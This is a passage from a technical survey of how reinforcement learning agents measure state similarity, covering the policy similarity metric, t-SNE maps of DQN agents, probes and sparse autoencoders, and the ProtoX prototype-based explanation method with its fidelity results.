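Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much a badly chosen augmentation can cost, using the version of the game in which the agent must jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. They trained each agent on 18 levels of each colour, again using the wide grid. All the agents solved at least 99.6% of the unseen green levels, which are easier. The results on unseen red levels were very different:

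| Method | Red test levels solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Random convolution | 6.2 |
| Standard protections against overfitting | 19.5 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity embeddings | 29.8 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 37.9 |

Random convolution had been the most useful single addition in the ordinary game, but it was the worst here because it hides the difference between red and green levels. The metric preserves that difference. If the agent should run at every step of the green level, the red jump frame and its green copy are at distance 1, because the right actions differ only at that step.

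The embeddings reduced but did not eliminate the damage from random convolution, and the best agent still failed about three-fifths of the red levels. Information about which training frames to separate was again not enough for the network to handle all the new ones.

In principle, researchers can also use the metric to check an alteration before training with it. If x is a state and f(x) is its altered copy, d(x, f(x)) is 0 when the same actions are right in both, now and later. Mirroring the image in a game about moving left or right would fail this test because it swaps the correct actions.

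The metric can also help an agent ignore features that just happen to predict the right action, like the clouds and timer in Sonic the Hedgehog. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a linear control problem without images, similar to the one Song and colleagues studied. Each observation combined 20 useful features with at least 500 distractors. The distractors predicted the right action within each training environment but changed in new ones, so an agent that saw only one environment could not tell them from the useful features.

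The experiment used two training environments. It paired observations, one from each environment, that were almost zero distance apart under the metric, and trained the network to give both the same representation. Only the useful features agree within a pair, so the network learns to ignore the distractors. In new environments with 500 distractors, its control cost differed by 0.03 from that of a controller that sees the true state. For the three other methods tested, the difference was between 25.8 and 32.6, although all the methods had solved the training environments.

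### Where the right actions come from

The main objection to the metric is that it requires good policies for the training tasks in advance. Agarwal and colleagues could compute the best actions in the jumping game, but in most problems of interest, finding them is the main difficulty.

One experiment tested how good the policies need to be by computing the metric from policies that take the wrong action with probability ε. The agent generalised about as well as before for ε up to 0.4, and worse only at 0.5, where the policy acts completely at random.

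A simple case helps explain this robustness. When two states have opposite best actions, the policy chooses the two actions with probabilities 1 − ε and ε in one state and the reverse in the other. If we ignore how mistakes affect which states follow, D is 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.4, D is still 0.2, and with β = 0.01 the loss still treats the states as entirely different. At ε = 0.5, D is 0 everywhere and the metric can't distinguish any states.

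The test favoured the method in two ways. The agent still imitated the correct actions, so the poor policies affected only the metric. The mistakes were also equally likely everywhere, which preserved the pattern of right actions. A learned policy may instead make mistakes consistently in some levels and not in others, which the test doesn't cover. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the error in the distance between two states is at most the sum of two terms, one for each state, that measure how far the imperfect policy departs from the best one from that state onward.

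Even with perfect policies, the metric can place equivalent frames far apart if several actions are equally good. Suppose we changed the game so that a jump succeeded from either of two neighbouring columns. A policy might use the earlier column in one level and the later column in another. The metric would then match each frame before the jump with one that is a column off, and two frames at the same distance from the obstacle could be 1.9 apart. Agarwal and colleagues assume that each environment has only one best policy.

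The method was also tested with policies that agents had learned themselves. The tests used six simulated control tasks, such as walking and catching a ball in a cup, with two background videos in training and 30 unseen ones in testing. Agents first trained for 500,000 steps with DrQ, the method based on small image shifts, and the metric was computed from the policies they learned. A second round of training with the embeddings then averaged about 739 out of 1,000 across the six tasks, compared with about 679 for another 500,000 steps of DrQ from the same starting point. Training with the embeddings scored higher on every task, so the learned policies were good enough to be useful, though the method required a complete extra round of training.

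### Later work on the metric

Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, found a flaw in how the metric is estimated when the environment or the policy involves chance. The usual estimate draws the two next states independently, so a state can be at a nonzero distance from itself, as with MICo. Their correction uses the same random numbers for both draws, so identical states produce identical next states and the distance between them is 0.

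Bertran and colleagues tested the correction on the same six control tasks, made harder by a moving camera. DrQ alone averaged about 289. Adding policy similarity embeddings raised this to 397, and the correction raised it to 420. Adding DBC, which uses rewards, lowered DrQ's average to 196 without the correction, but a corrected reward-based version reached 447. Much of the improvement over DrQ came from two of the tasks, and they could not explain why some tasks benefited and others did not.

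They conclude that reward-based and policy-based distances perform similarly once the estimates are corrected. This seems to conflict with the jumping benchmark, where the policy-based distance helped a great deal and the reward-based one did harm. The results probably differ because the control tasks vary only the background and camera. The same body position then earns the same rewards and needs the same actions in every version, so both distances group the same states. In the jumping game, moving the obstacle changes when the right action earns its reward, so the two distances group states differently.

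Luo and colleagues compared five methods in their large study, but did not include the policy similarity metric. Their finding that a metric loss adds little to self-prediction therefore concerns reward-based distances, and it is unclear whether the finding also holds for the policy similarity metric.

Other researchers have changed what the metric compares. *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses actions to identify which parts of an image matter, but learns from sequences of actions instead of matching distances one step at a time. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses rewards again and defines a distance between states in different environments, such as a simulator and the real world. It proves tighter bounds than the ordinary bisimulation metric on how much an agent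 loses by transferring a policy. Most of these bounds still divide by 1 − γ, so they become very loose as γ approaches 1. The bound for the policy similarity metric has the same weakness, with a multiplier of 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99.

Looking ahead does not solve the problem in Jong and Stone's example either. If the best policy goes right in both the good state and the poor one, and the attempt then ends, the policy similarity metric puts them at distance 0, although one is worth 3 and the other 1. An agent that merged them and learned by estimating values would still make the wrong first move. Echchahed and Castro list similar values as one of the properties that states with nearby representations should have, and this metric doesn't ensure that.

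The problem did not affect the jumping agents because they learned by imitation. In the control tasks, agents did learn values, but the metric only influenced their encoder, and the states it matched across backgrounds had the same value. The problem is more serious when the goal is to estimate values. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) studies how to estimate a policy's return using data collected by other policies. In a small grid world, a version of the policy similarity metric grouped state-action pairs in a way that made it unsuitable for this purpose.

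## What trained networks treat as alike

The measures described so far compare states by rules that researchers chose. A trained network also groups states, by representing some closer together than others. On one view, anyone who wants to understand an agent should therefore examine which states its network groups together.

An early answer came in 2015 from a team at DeepMind, which had introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) two years earlier. The 2015 version learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. It estimates the value of each action from its last hidden layer, h(s), a list of 512 numbers:

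Q(s, a) = wₐ · h(s) + bₐ.

The weights wₐ and the constant bₐ differ from action to action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

The team recorded this layer during games of Space Invaders and drew a map in which each point was a game state. States that looked alike were usually close together, as were some that looked different but had similar expected reward. The formula makes this unsurprising, because training adjusts the layer only to improve the value estimates, so nothing keeps two states apart merely because they look different. Another map combined two hours of the agent's play with 30 minutes of human play. The two sets of points overlapped, which suggests that the representation also works for states that another player reaches.

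### How t-SNE draws a map

Both maps used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places points with many coordinates on a flat page and tries to keep neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. For each point i, t-SNE first turns the distances dᵢⱼ to all the other points into shares that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²).

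If three states lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from state i, and σᵢ is 1, their shares are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The program computes a separate σᵢ for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.

The program then averages the shares in the two directions and scales them to get one closeness, pᵢⱼ, for each pair. It computes a similar closeness, qᵢⱼ, from the positions on the page, proportional to 1 / (1 + squared distance). It then moves the points to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all pairs. This sum increases a lot when the map separates true neighbours, but only a little when it puts two unrelated points side by side.

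### Reading the map of an agent

Zahavy and colleagues used such maps to work out what DQN agents had learned in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded 120,000 states, along with the 512 numbers the last hidden layer produced for each state. They reduced each set of 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then ran t-SNE.

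They also wrote programs to extract facts from each game, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left, and coloured the map by one fact at a time. States in a region with a single colour share that fact. They then traced the agent's path across the map. If the agent entered a region at one place and left it at another, they interpreted the region as a skill.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. In three clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and it stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was finished. It then moved to clusters in which the ball was mostly above the bricks, where the agent can score without much risk. Another cluster came from a bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, like those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy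 and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents both the game's pixels and how the game works.

In Seaquest, the best policy is not a smooth function of the image. The player's submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing refills the oxygen if the submarine has collected a diver; otherwise, the player loses a life. Whether the agent should surface therefore depends on the few pixels that show if it has a diver.

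The agent's network separated these states, and some clusters contained only states with a diver. The agent had also learned not to surface fully unless it had one. But it had not learned how valuable divers are. Its value estimates did not rise when it had a diver, it sometimes shot at divers, and it never collected more than two, although the large reward requires six. It scored about 5,000 points, while human experts score about 100,000. A separate cluster for a fact therefore doesn't show that the agent uses that fact well.

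In the Pacman map, states with a bonus box worth 100 points formed their own cluster, but their estimated values were lower than those of other states. DQN training caps every reward at 1, so the agent got no more reward for the box than for an ordinary brick.

### Finding the groups automatically

Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, acknowledged that reading a map by eye was slow and that the earlier claim about skills had no quantitative support. They used a clustering program instead. It grouped states by their two map coordinates and estimated value, and also took into account the states just before and after each one. They then treated a skill as a move from one cluster to another.

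*Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) used 20 such clusters for Breakout and Pacman. The agent usually moved from one cluster to only a few others, so the clusters captured stages of play. Some matched a clear purpose of the agent's, such as digging the left tunnel, while others led to many clusters and had blurred average images.

Baram and colleagues compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of the random ones scored better on any measure. This is a weak test, since any grouping that keeps consecutive frames together should beat a random one. A better test used the clusters to predict bad games. The program stopped a game when the agent's moves between clusters began to resemble those from its worst games. The games it let continue averaged 400 points in Breakout, against 293 for all games. In Seaquest the averages were 6,780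 and 5,641, and in Pacman 241 and 230. The agent did not improve, because the program only removed games that were going badly. But the clusters contained information about how well the agent was playing, at least in Breakout and Seaquest.

### What a map cannot show

Distances in a t-SNE map can be badly misleading. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped data whose structure they knew. Two clusters came out about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. Three clusters looked equally far apart at some settings, although one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 2, pure noise formed striking clumps. Baram and colleagues used a perplexity of 30, at which the noise looked evenly spread, so this last error is less likely in their maps.

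Bergam and colleagues proved that a map can't show how strongly the original data are clustered. Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the shares, because the extra factor cancels out of their formula, so the map stays the same too. In the example above, adding 1,000 to the squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 gives distances of about 31.64, 31.69 and 31.76. The third state was three times as far away as the first and is now only 0.4% farther, but the shares are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A map with perfectly separated clusters can therefore come from data with almost no separation. In one experiment, adding a single point midway between two high-dimensional clusters destroyed their separation on the map.

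The proof allows the data to have almost as many dimensions as points. The Atari data had 120,000 points and only 50 dimensions, so the proof does not show that the Atari maps are wrong. Earlier work also proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. But a gap between groups of states in a t-SNE map is not enough to establish that the layer's activations for those groups are separated.

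The viewer names the clusters. Zahavy and colleagues could colour the map only by facts they had thought to extract, and a cluster's states may share several of these facts. In Pacman, states in the same cluster shared both a pattern of remaining bricks and a location in the maze, and we can't tell from the colours which of these the network relies on.

A map also describes only one network. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Atari Model Zoo* that each training run produces its own representation, so it is unclear how to place several agents on one map of this kind. They instead mapped the 1,024 bits of the game's memory, which have the same meaning for every agent. Their map shows which situations different agents reach, but not which ones the agents' networks treat as alike.

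Even exact distances in the layer would not tell us what the agent will do. DQN's formula does guarantee that two states close together in the last hidden layer have similar value estimates:

|Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)| ≤ ‖wₐ‖ · ‖h(s) − h(t)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the L2 length of a list. But a small difference in value can change which action comes first.

Suppose the layer has three numbers: the value of going left, the value of going right, and a third that has no effect. The agent chooses the direction with the higher value. It therefore goes left in the state (0.50, 0.49, 0) and right in (0.49, 0.50, 0), although the two are only about 0.014 apart. The states (0.50, 0.49, 0) and (0.50, 0.49, 10) are 10 apart, but the agent goes left in both. In a real network, low oxygen might lower the estimated values of all actions equally, which would shape the map without affecting the agent's choice.

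### Groups that cut across appearance

The scenery changes little within each Atari game that these researchers mapped, so states that need similar actions often look similar too. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) argue in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* that the Atari maps therefore cannot show whether a network groups states by meaning or by pixels. They used Procgen, whose games generate new levels with varied layouts and backgrounds.

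The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In an added module, a small network reduced each state's representation to two numbers, and eight movable centres divided the resulting plane into clusters. Halving the number of states or changing the random seed did not move the points, whereas t-SNE maps of the same agent changed drastically.

The researchers measured how far, in pixels, the frames in each cluster were from the cluster's average image, and how often the agent moved to a different cluster from one frame to the next. They did this for 50,000 states with a trained network and again with an untrained one.

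| Game | Pixel distance, untrained | Pixel distance, trained | Chance of changing cluster, untrained | Chance of changing cluster, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 77.1 | 100.0 | 28.3% | 10.8% |
| Jumper | 104.6 | 110.3 | 58.3% | 22.2% |
| Ninja | 87.6 | 141.5 | 27.1% | 26.8% |

After training, the clusters contained frames that looked less alike, especially in Ninja. In FruitBot and Jumper, the agent also stayed in each cluster longer, so the clusters corresponded more closely to stretches of continuous behaviour.

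The researchers conclude that such groups arise naturally as an agent learns, but their evidence for this is weaker. A t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent showed no clear clusters. The added module was trained along with the agent, and the researchers acknowledge that it made the clusters in the agent's own representation denser. The agent with the module scored about as well as an ordinary one, so the groups did not hurt its performance.

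Fifteen people watched clips from each cluster and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the clips showed the same skill, matched a written description and helped them understand the agent. Average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50. The evaluators had no random clusters for comparison, and people can agree that clips belong together without knowing what the network used to group them.

In the game Jumper, the player uses a radar to find a carrot. A viewer might describe one of the network's clusters of frames as "the agent is touching the carrot below", but some frames in it show no carrot. When the researchers erased the carrot from another frame, the network still put that frame in the same cluster. The network seems to group these frames by the radar rather than the carrot, though the researchers tested only one frame.

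### Changing the representation

Erasing the carrot showed only what the cluster depended on. To test what the action depended on, we can change the representation itself and watch what the agent does. In Seaquest, we could alter only the part of the layer that represents the diver and see whether the agent still surfaces. The same test would be useful for programs that explain an action with stored examples, because an example can be close to the current state in some layer without that closeness having affected the action.

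In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent receives a symbolic 8-by-8 grid instead of an image, so its errors can't come from poor vision. The researchers suspected that the agent stores, for each square, the direction in which it plans to next push a box off that square, if any. Two boards that look quite different would then be alike in this respect if the agent plans the same push.

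The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. A probe gives each possible answer k a score, wₖ · g, and picks the answer with the highest score. Here g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, and wₖ is the probe's list of 32 weights for answer k. With five possible answers (four directions and "never"), a probe had only 160 weights and could compute little by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the visible board, so the network had already computed the plan.

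A probe shows that the information is present, but the policy might still ignore it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan by adding wₖ, a probe's weights for answer k, to the network's activations g. This raises the score of answer k by wₖ · wₖ, which is 25 if the weights are (3, 4). The edits steered the agent into forming and carrying out the plans the researchers had chosen. This is much stronger evidence than a map, because it shows that changing the representation changes the behaviour predictably.

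The result of such a test can depend on how the researchers make the edit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measures how often the agent's action changes to match an edit. On difficult levels, the effect appeared only with a more precise edit than the one Bush and colleagues used. If an edit has no effect, the policy may not use the information, or the edit may have been too imprecise.

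Researchers can also test a representation by removing part of it. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only a small set of neurons in one layer was active while agents played Pong. Removing that set reduced all six agents to random play. This shows that the policy needed those neurons, but not what any single neuron represents.

Removing a layer can also show that it matters less than it appears to. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports that an agent could still solve mazes with an entire layer removed, although it took more steps on average. Even if a map of that layer had shown clear clusters, the agent did not need them to solve mazes.

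### Features instead of clusters

A cluster gives each state a single label, but two states can be alike in one way and different in another. Two Seaquest frames may both show low oxygen while only one has a diver on board. Researchers have therefore recently tried to break a representation into many features that can overlap.

Individual neurons are often poor candidates for these features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a network may represent more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron's activation mixes several of them. But Such and colleagues found a neuron in one Seaquest agent that responded to submarines, though they found none like it in agents trained by evolutionary methods.

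A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the mixing. It converts the layer's numbers into a longer list of almost all zeros, then reconstructs the original numbers from that list as closely as it can. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, it works best when each entry, or feature, stands for one quantity that appears in some states and not in others. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the method to 500 recorded attempts by a robot policy, to look for features that go with success or failure. Its autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps at most 64 of them, or about 3%, for each moment. We can then compare two moments by the features they share instead of by whether they belong to the same cluster.

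Someone still has to determine what each feature means. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that puts shapes into buckets according to hidden rules, and compares its features with concepts that people defined, such as which shape the agent picked. The precision of feature j for concept c is

P(c is true | feature j is active).

If a feature is active in 200 decisions and the agent picked a triangle in 180 of them, the feature's precision for "picked a triangle" is 0.9. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores robot features against events identified in recordings of the robot's behaviour without using the autoencoder. It also warns against assuming that the features will separate cleanly, because a robot policy may not contain clean, reusable concepts.

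A feature's high precision shows only a correlation. A feature that is active whenever the agent picks a triangle may cause the choice, or it may only indicate that a triangle is nearby. Researchers can distinguish these cases by switching the feature off and checking whether the agent still picks the triangle.

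## Explaining an action by examples alike in looks and in scenario

Probing or editing a network requires access to its internal numbers, but someone who wants to understand an agent may have only a recording of the images it received and the actions it took. ProtoX, which Ragodos and colleagues introduced in 2022, works from such a recording. It explains an action by comparing the current frame with a few dozen stored frames, called prototypes, each representing a typical situation in the agent's play.

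The approach comes from image classification, where a program might label a bird a red-bellied woodpecker because its head resembles the red head in one stored photograph and its wings resemble the striped wings in another. ProtoX explains actions in a similar way. When Mario jumps in front of a pipe, ProtoX can show stored frames in which Mario jumped at a pipe, at a hole or under a brick, and give a number for how much each frame counts towards jumping.

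Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, highlight the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice, but they don't show why those parts lead to a particular action. Decision trees give reasons, but they need meaningful inputs, such as the coordinates of a ball, which someone has to extract from the images by hand.

### Why the method uses two kinds of similarity

In their slides on ProtoX, *Explaining a Reinforcement Learning Agent via Prototyping*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2022) name two challenges: finding the prototypes and deciding how to measure similarity between a prototype and a new state.

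The researchers want the measure to account for looks because people may be confused and stop believing the explanation if the program presents two frames that look entirely different as similar. But a measure based only on looks would match a pipe only with other pipes, even though a hole is also a reason to jump. So they also want the measure to account for scenario similarity. They define a scenario as a collection of states in which the agent takes the same action for similar reasons. They think scenario similarity adds more to an explanation than visual similarity does, because it makes the viewer ask what two different-looking frames have in common.

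The words "for similar reasons" are hard to apply because a recording contains frames and actions but no reasons. Agarwal and colleagues' policy similarity metric comes a little closer by comparing both current and later actions, whereas ProtoX uses only the current action and closeness in time. Whether a pipe and a hole belong to one scenario or two is also unclear, because Ragodos and colleagues describe them as different scenarios for jumping in one example and as similar ones in another.

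### Training the encoder on groups of four frames

The researchers let the agent play and recorded 30,000 pairs of input and action. Each input is a stack of the most recent frames, which we call a frame for short. ProtoX learns from these pairs by behavioural cloning, which means training a network to predict the recorded actions. It doesn't need rewards, the rules of the game or access to the agent's network.

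They trained the encoder, f, before the rest of the program. Each training example consists of four frames:

- The anchor, s, is any frame from the recording.
- The positive, s⁺, comes from within a short time window around the anchor, and the agent took the same action in it.
- The near negative, s⁻, comes from the same window, but the agent took a different action.
- The far negative, s⁻⁻, comes from outside the window, whatever the action.

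The loss for the four frames is

max(‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² − ‖f(s) − f(s⁻)‖² + m₁, 0) + max(‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² − ‖f(s⁻) − f(s⁻⁻)‖² + m₂, 0).

The first part is zero when the squared distance from the anchor to the near negative exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the positive by at least m₁. The second part is zero when the squared distance between the two negatives exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the positive by at least m₂. If both margins are 4, and the squared distances are 2 from anchor to positive, 3 from anchor to near negative and 10 between the negatives, the first part is 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 and the second is 0. Training then pulls the positive closer to the anchor and pushes the near negative away.

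The encoder is also part of a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. This trains the encoder to record how the frame looks. The researchers froze the encoder after this training, so ProtoX's later training could not change it.

### Is this a measure of looks?

Ragodos and colleagues present this stage as the one that teaches ProtoX visual similarity, because frames close together in time usually look alike. But the near negative is also close in time, so it often looks as much like the anchor as the positive does. The loss pushes the near negative away only because the agent took a different action.

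In the simplified jumping game, a measure of visual similarity should place the jump frame very close to the frame before it, yet this loss would train the encoder to separate them. The resulting measure combines looks, time and action. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they write that the encoder also captures "functional and temporal similarity". But they also write that its training does not involve the later task, which is hard to accept because that task is to predict the same actions that determined which frames counted as positive.

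The loss also does little to bring a pipe and a hole together. Positives come from the same stretch of play as the anchor, so a pipe and a hole far apart in the level never form a positive pair. The loss doesn't push the anchor directly away from the far negative either, because its second part measures the distance between the two negatives. How close the pipe and the hole end up therefore depends largely on image reconstruction and side effects of training.

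The researchers took a frame of Mario jumping over a hole, found the 30 frames closest to it and laid them over one another. The overlay also showed Mario in mid-jump over a hole. They report that the closest frames generally look almost identical to the original, and that less close ones tend to come from shortly before or after it. So the encoder keeps a good deal of visual similarity, at least among frames that share an action.

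### A layer that may change distances only slightly

To add scenario similarity, ProtoX multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix, A, which it learns together with the prototypes. This linear layer can move frames closer together if that helps predict the agent's actions. To stop it from undoing the work of the encoder, the researchers added a penalty:

Iso = ‖AᵀA − I‖².

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. The penalty is zero if A is an isometry, meaning it preserves every distance, as a rotation does.

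The researchers looked again at the frame of Mario jumping over the hole. After the linear layer, its 30 nearest neighbours included frames of him jumping over a green pipe. This is their clearest example of scenario similarity, but it is hard to reconcile with the penalty.

Suppose the layer changes every squared distance by at most a fraction ε. Let D₁ be the squared distance from the current frame to a near neighbour, and D₂ the squared distance to a farther one. After the layer, the first is at most (1 + ε)D₁ and the second is at least (1 − ε)D₂. The two neighbours can change places only if

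D₂ / D₁ < (1 + ε) / (1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.22, or about 1.11 for ordinary distances after taking the square root. A pipe frame could then rank as nearer than a hole frame only if it was originally at most 11% farther away.

A penalty of at most δ guarantees only that squared distances grow by no more than a fraction √δ, because the penalty is the square of the quantity that limits the change. Ragodos and colleagues give this limit as δ. The table illustrates the difference.

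| Penalty | Largest change in squared distance | How much farther a frame can be and still overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 73% |

There are two possible explanations for the green pipe. The pipe frames may already have been almost as close as the hole frames, so that a small change by the layer was enough to determine which were closer. This may happen often, because a representation contains many numbers and distances between long lists of numbers tend to be similar. Or the penalty may have stayed large, and the layer may have changed the distances a lot and lost part of the similarity that the encoder had learned.

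The size of the penalty after training would help decide between them. The paper's main text does not give it and leaves further analysis of the layer to a supplement. A public copy of the code by Ragodos and colleagues omits the trained models, so measuring the penalty from that copy would require training ProtoX again. The main text uses t-SNE maps to show why the layer is useful, but such maps are a poor guide to the original distances.

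An exactly isometric layer would be useless, because it would leave every distance between frames unchanged, and ProtoX could get the same similarity scores without it by rotating the prototypes. The layer can add scenario similarity only to the extent that it departs from isometry, so the weight on the penalty determines how much of the encoder's similarity ProtoX trades for scenario similarity.

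### From similarity to evidence

ProtoX learns a fixed number of prototypes for each action. Each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as the output of the linear layer. If a frame lies at L2 distance d from a prototype, their similarity is

exp(−0.05 × d).

The similarity is 1 at distance 0, one half at a distance of about 14, and about 0.05 at a distance of 60. For each action, ProtoX multiplies the state's similarity to every prototype by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the evidence for that action. A prototype with a negative weight counts against the action. ProtoX predicts the action with the most evidence. In the researchers' example of Mario in front of a pipe, moving right and jumping had the most evidence, at 27.8.

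A smaller example shows how the sum works. The numbers here are invented, and there are only three prototypes and two actions.

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for jumping | Weight for running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping at a pipe | 4 | 0.82 | 10 | −3 |
| Jumping at a hole | 12 | 0.55 | 8 | −2 |
| Running on clear ground | 6 | 0.74 | −4 | 12 |

The evidence for jumping is 8.2 + 4.4 − 3.0 = 9.6, and the evidence for running is −2.5 − 1.1 + 8.9 = 5.3. ProtoX therefore predicts a jump.

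In this sum, the pipe and the hole both support jumping without having to be close to each other, because each has its own prototype and both prototypes have a positive weight for that action. ProtoX can therefore link pipes with holes through the weights, even if the linear layer barely moves anything. But this link means only that the agent jumps in both cases, and any two prototypes for jumping would have it, whatever the reasons for the jumps.

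The example also shows how far apart look-alike frames must be for ProtoX to choose different actions for them. If a second frame lies at distance r from the first, its distance to any prototype differs by at most r, and its similarity to that prototype by at most 0.05r. The weights for jumping and running differ by 13, 10 and 16 for the three prototypes, a total of 39, so the lead of jumping over running can change by at most 0.05 × 39 × r, or 1.95r. That lead is about 4.3 for the first frame, so ProtoX must predict a jump for every frame within about 2.2 units of it.

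If the encoder measured only visual similarity, the frame just before a jump would probably fall inside that radius, and ProtoX would predict the jump too early. Larger weights would shrink the radius, but they would also make the prediction more sensitive to every other small change in the image. This is a good reason to include the near negative in the encoder's training. Including it improves the predictions but reduces the visual similarity that was supposed to win the viewer's trust.

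### Turning prototypes into real frames

ProtoX trains the prototypes, the linear layer and the weights together. The main term in its objective is the cross-entropy, which turns the evidence into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the action that the agent took. In the example above, jumping has a probability of about 0.986, so the penalty would be tiny if the agent jumped.

Besides the isometry penalty, the objective has three terms that shape the prototypes. The clustering term pulls together each frame and the nearest prototype for its action. The separation term pushes apart each frame and the nearest prototype for any other action. The representability term keeps every prototype near at least one recorded frame. Since the encoder is frozen and the linear layer should change distances only a little, these terms must work mostly by moving the prototypes rather than the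 frames.

A prototype is a list of numbers that changes during training, so it may not correspond to any game image. Every 25 passes through the data, ProtoX therefore replaces each prototype with the representation of the closest recorded frame. This step, called projection, ensures that the viewer sees a real frame from the game.

Several prototypes often correspond to the same frame. ProtoX then keeps one copy and gives it the sum of their weights. For example, if two identical prototypes have weights of 4 and 6 for jumping, the merged one has a weight of 10, so the total evidence for jumping stays the same. In level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros., merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17. The final number was 12 for level 8-3, 33 for Pong and 42 for Seaquest.

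Ragodos and colleagues argue that having so few prototypes makes the explanations easy to follow. That is more convincing for 12 prototypes than for 42. Similarity falls slowly with distance, so a prototype 30 units away still has a similarity of 0.22 and can affect the prediction if its weight is large. A viewer who sees only the closest few frames may miss much of what decided the prediction. Even so, looking through 42 frames is far easier than looking through the tens of thousands that a nearest-neighbour controller such as VINN would have to store for a recording of this size.

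### How often ProtoX matches the agent

An explaining model's fidelity is how often it picks the same action as the agent. The researchers measured fidelity on 10,000 new frames for each game, using agents that played almost perfectly. They also measured it at flip points, where the agent has just changed its action. These points are a natural test of whether ProtoX can tell apart states that look alike.

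The baseline for comparison is ResNet-BC, an ordinary image network trained on the same recordings. It predicts actions without using prototypes or giving explanations. The table gives the percentage of actions each program predicted correctly.

| Game | ProtoX, all frames | ProtoX, flip points | ResNet-BC, all frames | ResNet-BC, flip points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95 | 84 | 95 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 96 | 87 | 98 | 99 |
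| Mario 1-1 | 93 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| Mario 8-3 | 95 | 89 | 99 | 99 |

Fidelity was high overall, averaging three points below that of the ordinary network. The researchers also tried VIPER, which builds a decision tree from features extracted from the game. It matched the agent on 45% of frames in Pong and 31% in Seaquest, with a tree of thousands of nodes. GAIfO, an imitation method that learns by interacting with the game, did worse than VIPER in both and reached at most 33% on any of the four games.

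High overall fidelity is easier to reach than it seems, because agents often repeat an action for many frames. If an agent changed its action at one step in ten, a program that always repeated the agent's last action would score 90% overall but zero at flip points, the steps where the action changes. ProtoX scored between 84% and 94% at flip points, so it learned something about when the agent switches.

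It still made mistakes more often at flip points in three of the four games. In Seaquest its error rate was 13% at flip points and 4% overall, and in Pong it was 16% and 5%. The overall rates include the flip points, so the rates on the other frames are lower. If one frame in ten in Pong were a flip point, the error rate on the other frames would be about 3.8%.

In Seaquest and Mario 8-3, ResNet-BC predicted 99% of the flips correctly, so the frames contained enough information to predict almost all of them, and 30,000 examples were enough to learn how. ProtoX lost some of that information, either because its encoder was frozen or because a weighted sum over a few dozen prototypes could not express the distinction. ResNet-BC differs from ProtoX in both respects, so we can't tell which mattered more. In Pong, ResNet-BC did slightly worse than ProtoX, so the difficulty there may come from the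 agent's play or the training data rather than the prototypes.

The results for Mario 1-1 don't fit the pattern. ProtoX did slightly better at flip points than overall, so sudden switches can't have caused most of its mistakes in that level. But the researchers trained everything with a single random seed, and a difference of one point could easily be chance.

Another limitation of testing at flip points is that ProtoX gets credit for predicting the new action at the switch even if it had already predicted that action one frame too early. A program that always jumped slightly too soon could score perfectly at flips from running to jumping. A stricter test would count a success only if ProtoX predicted both the old action just before the switch and the new one just after it.

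### Reading the prototypes

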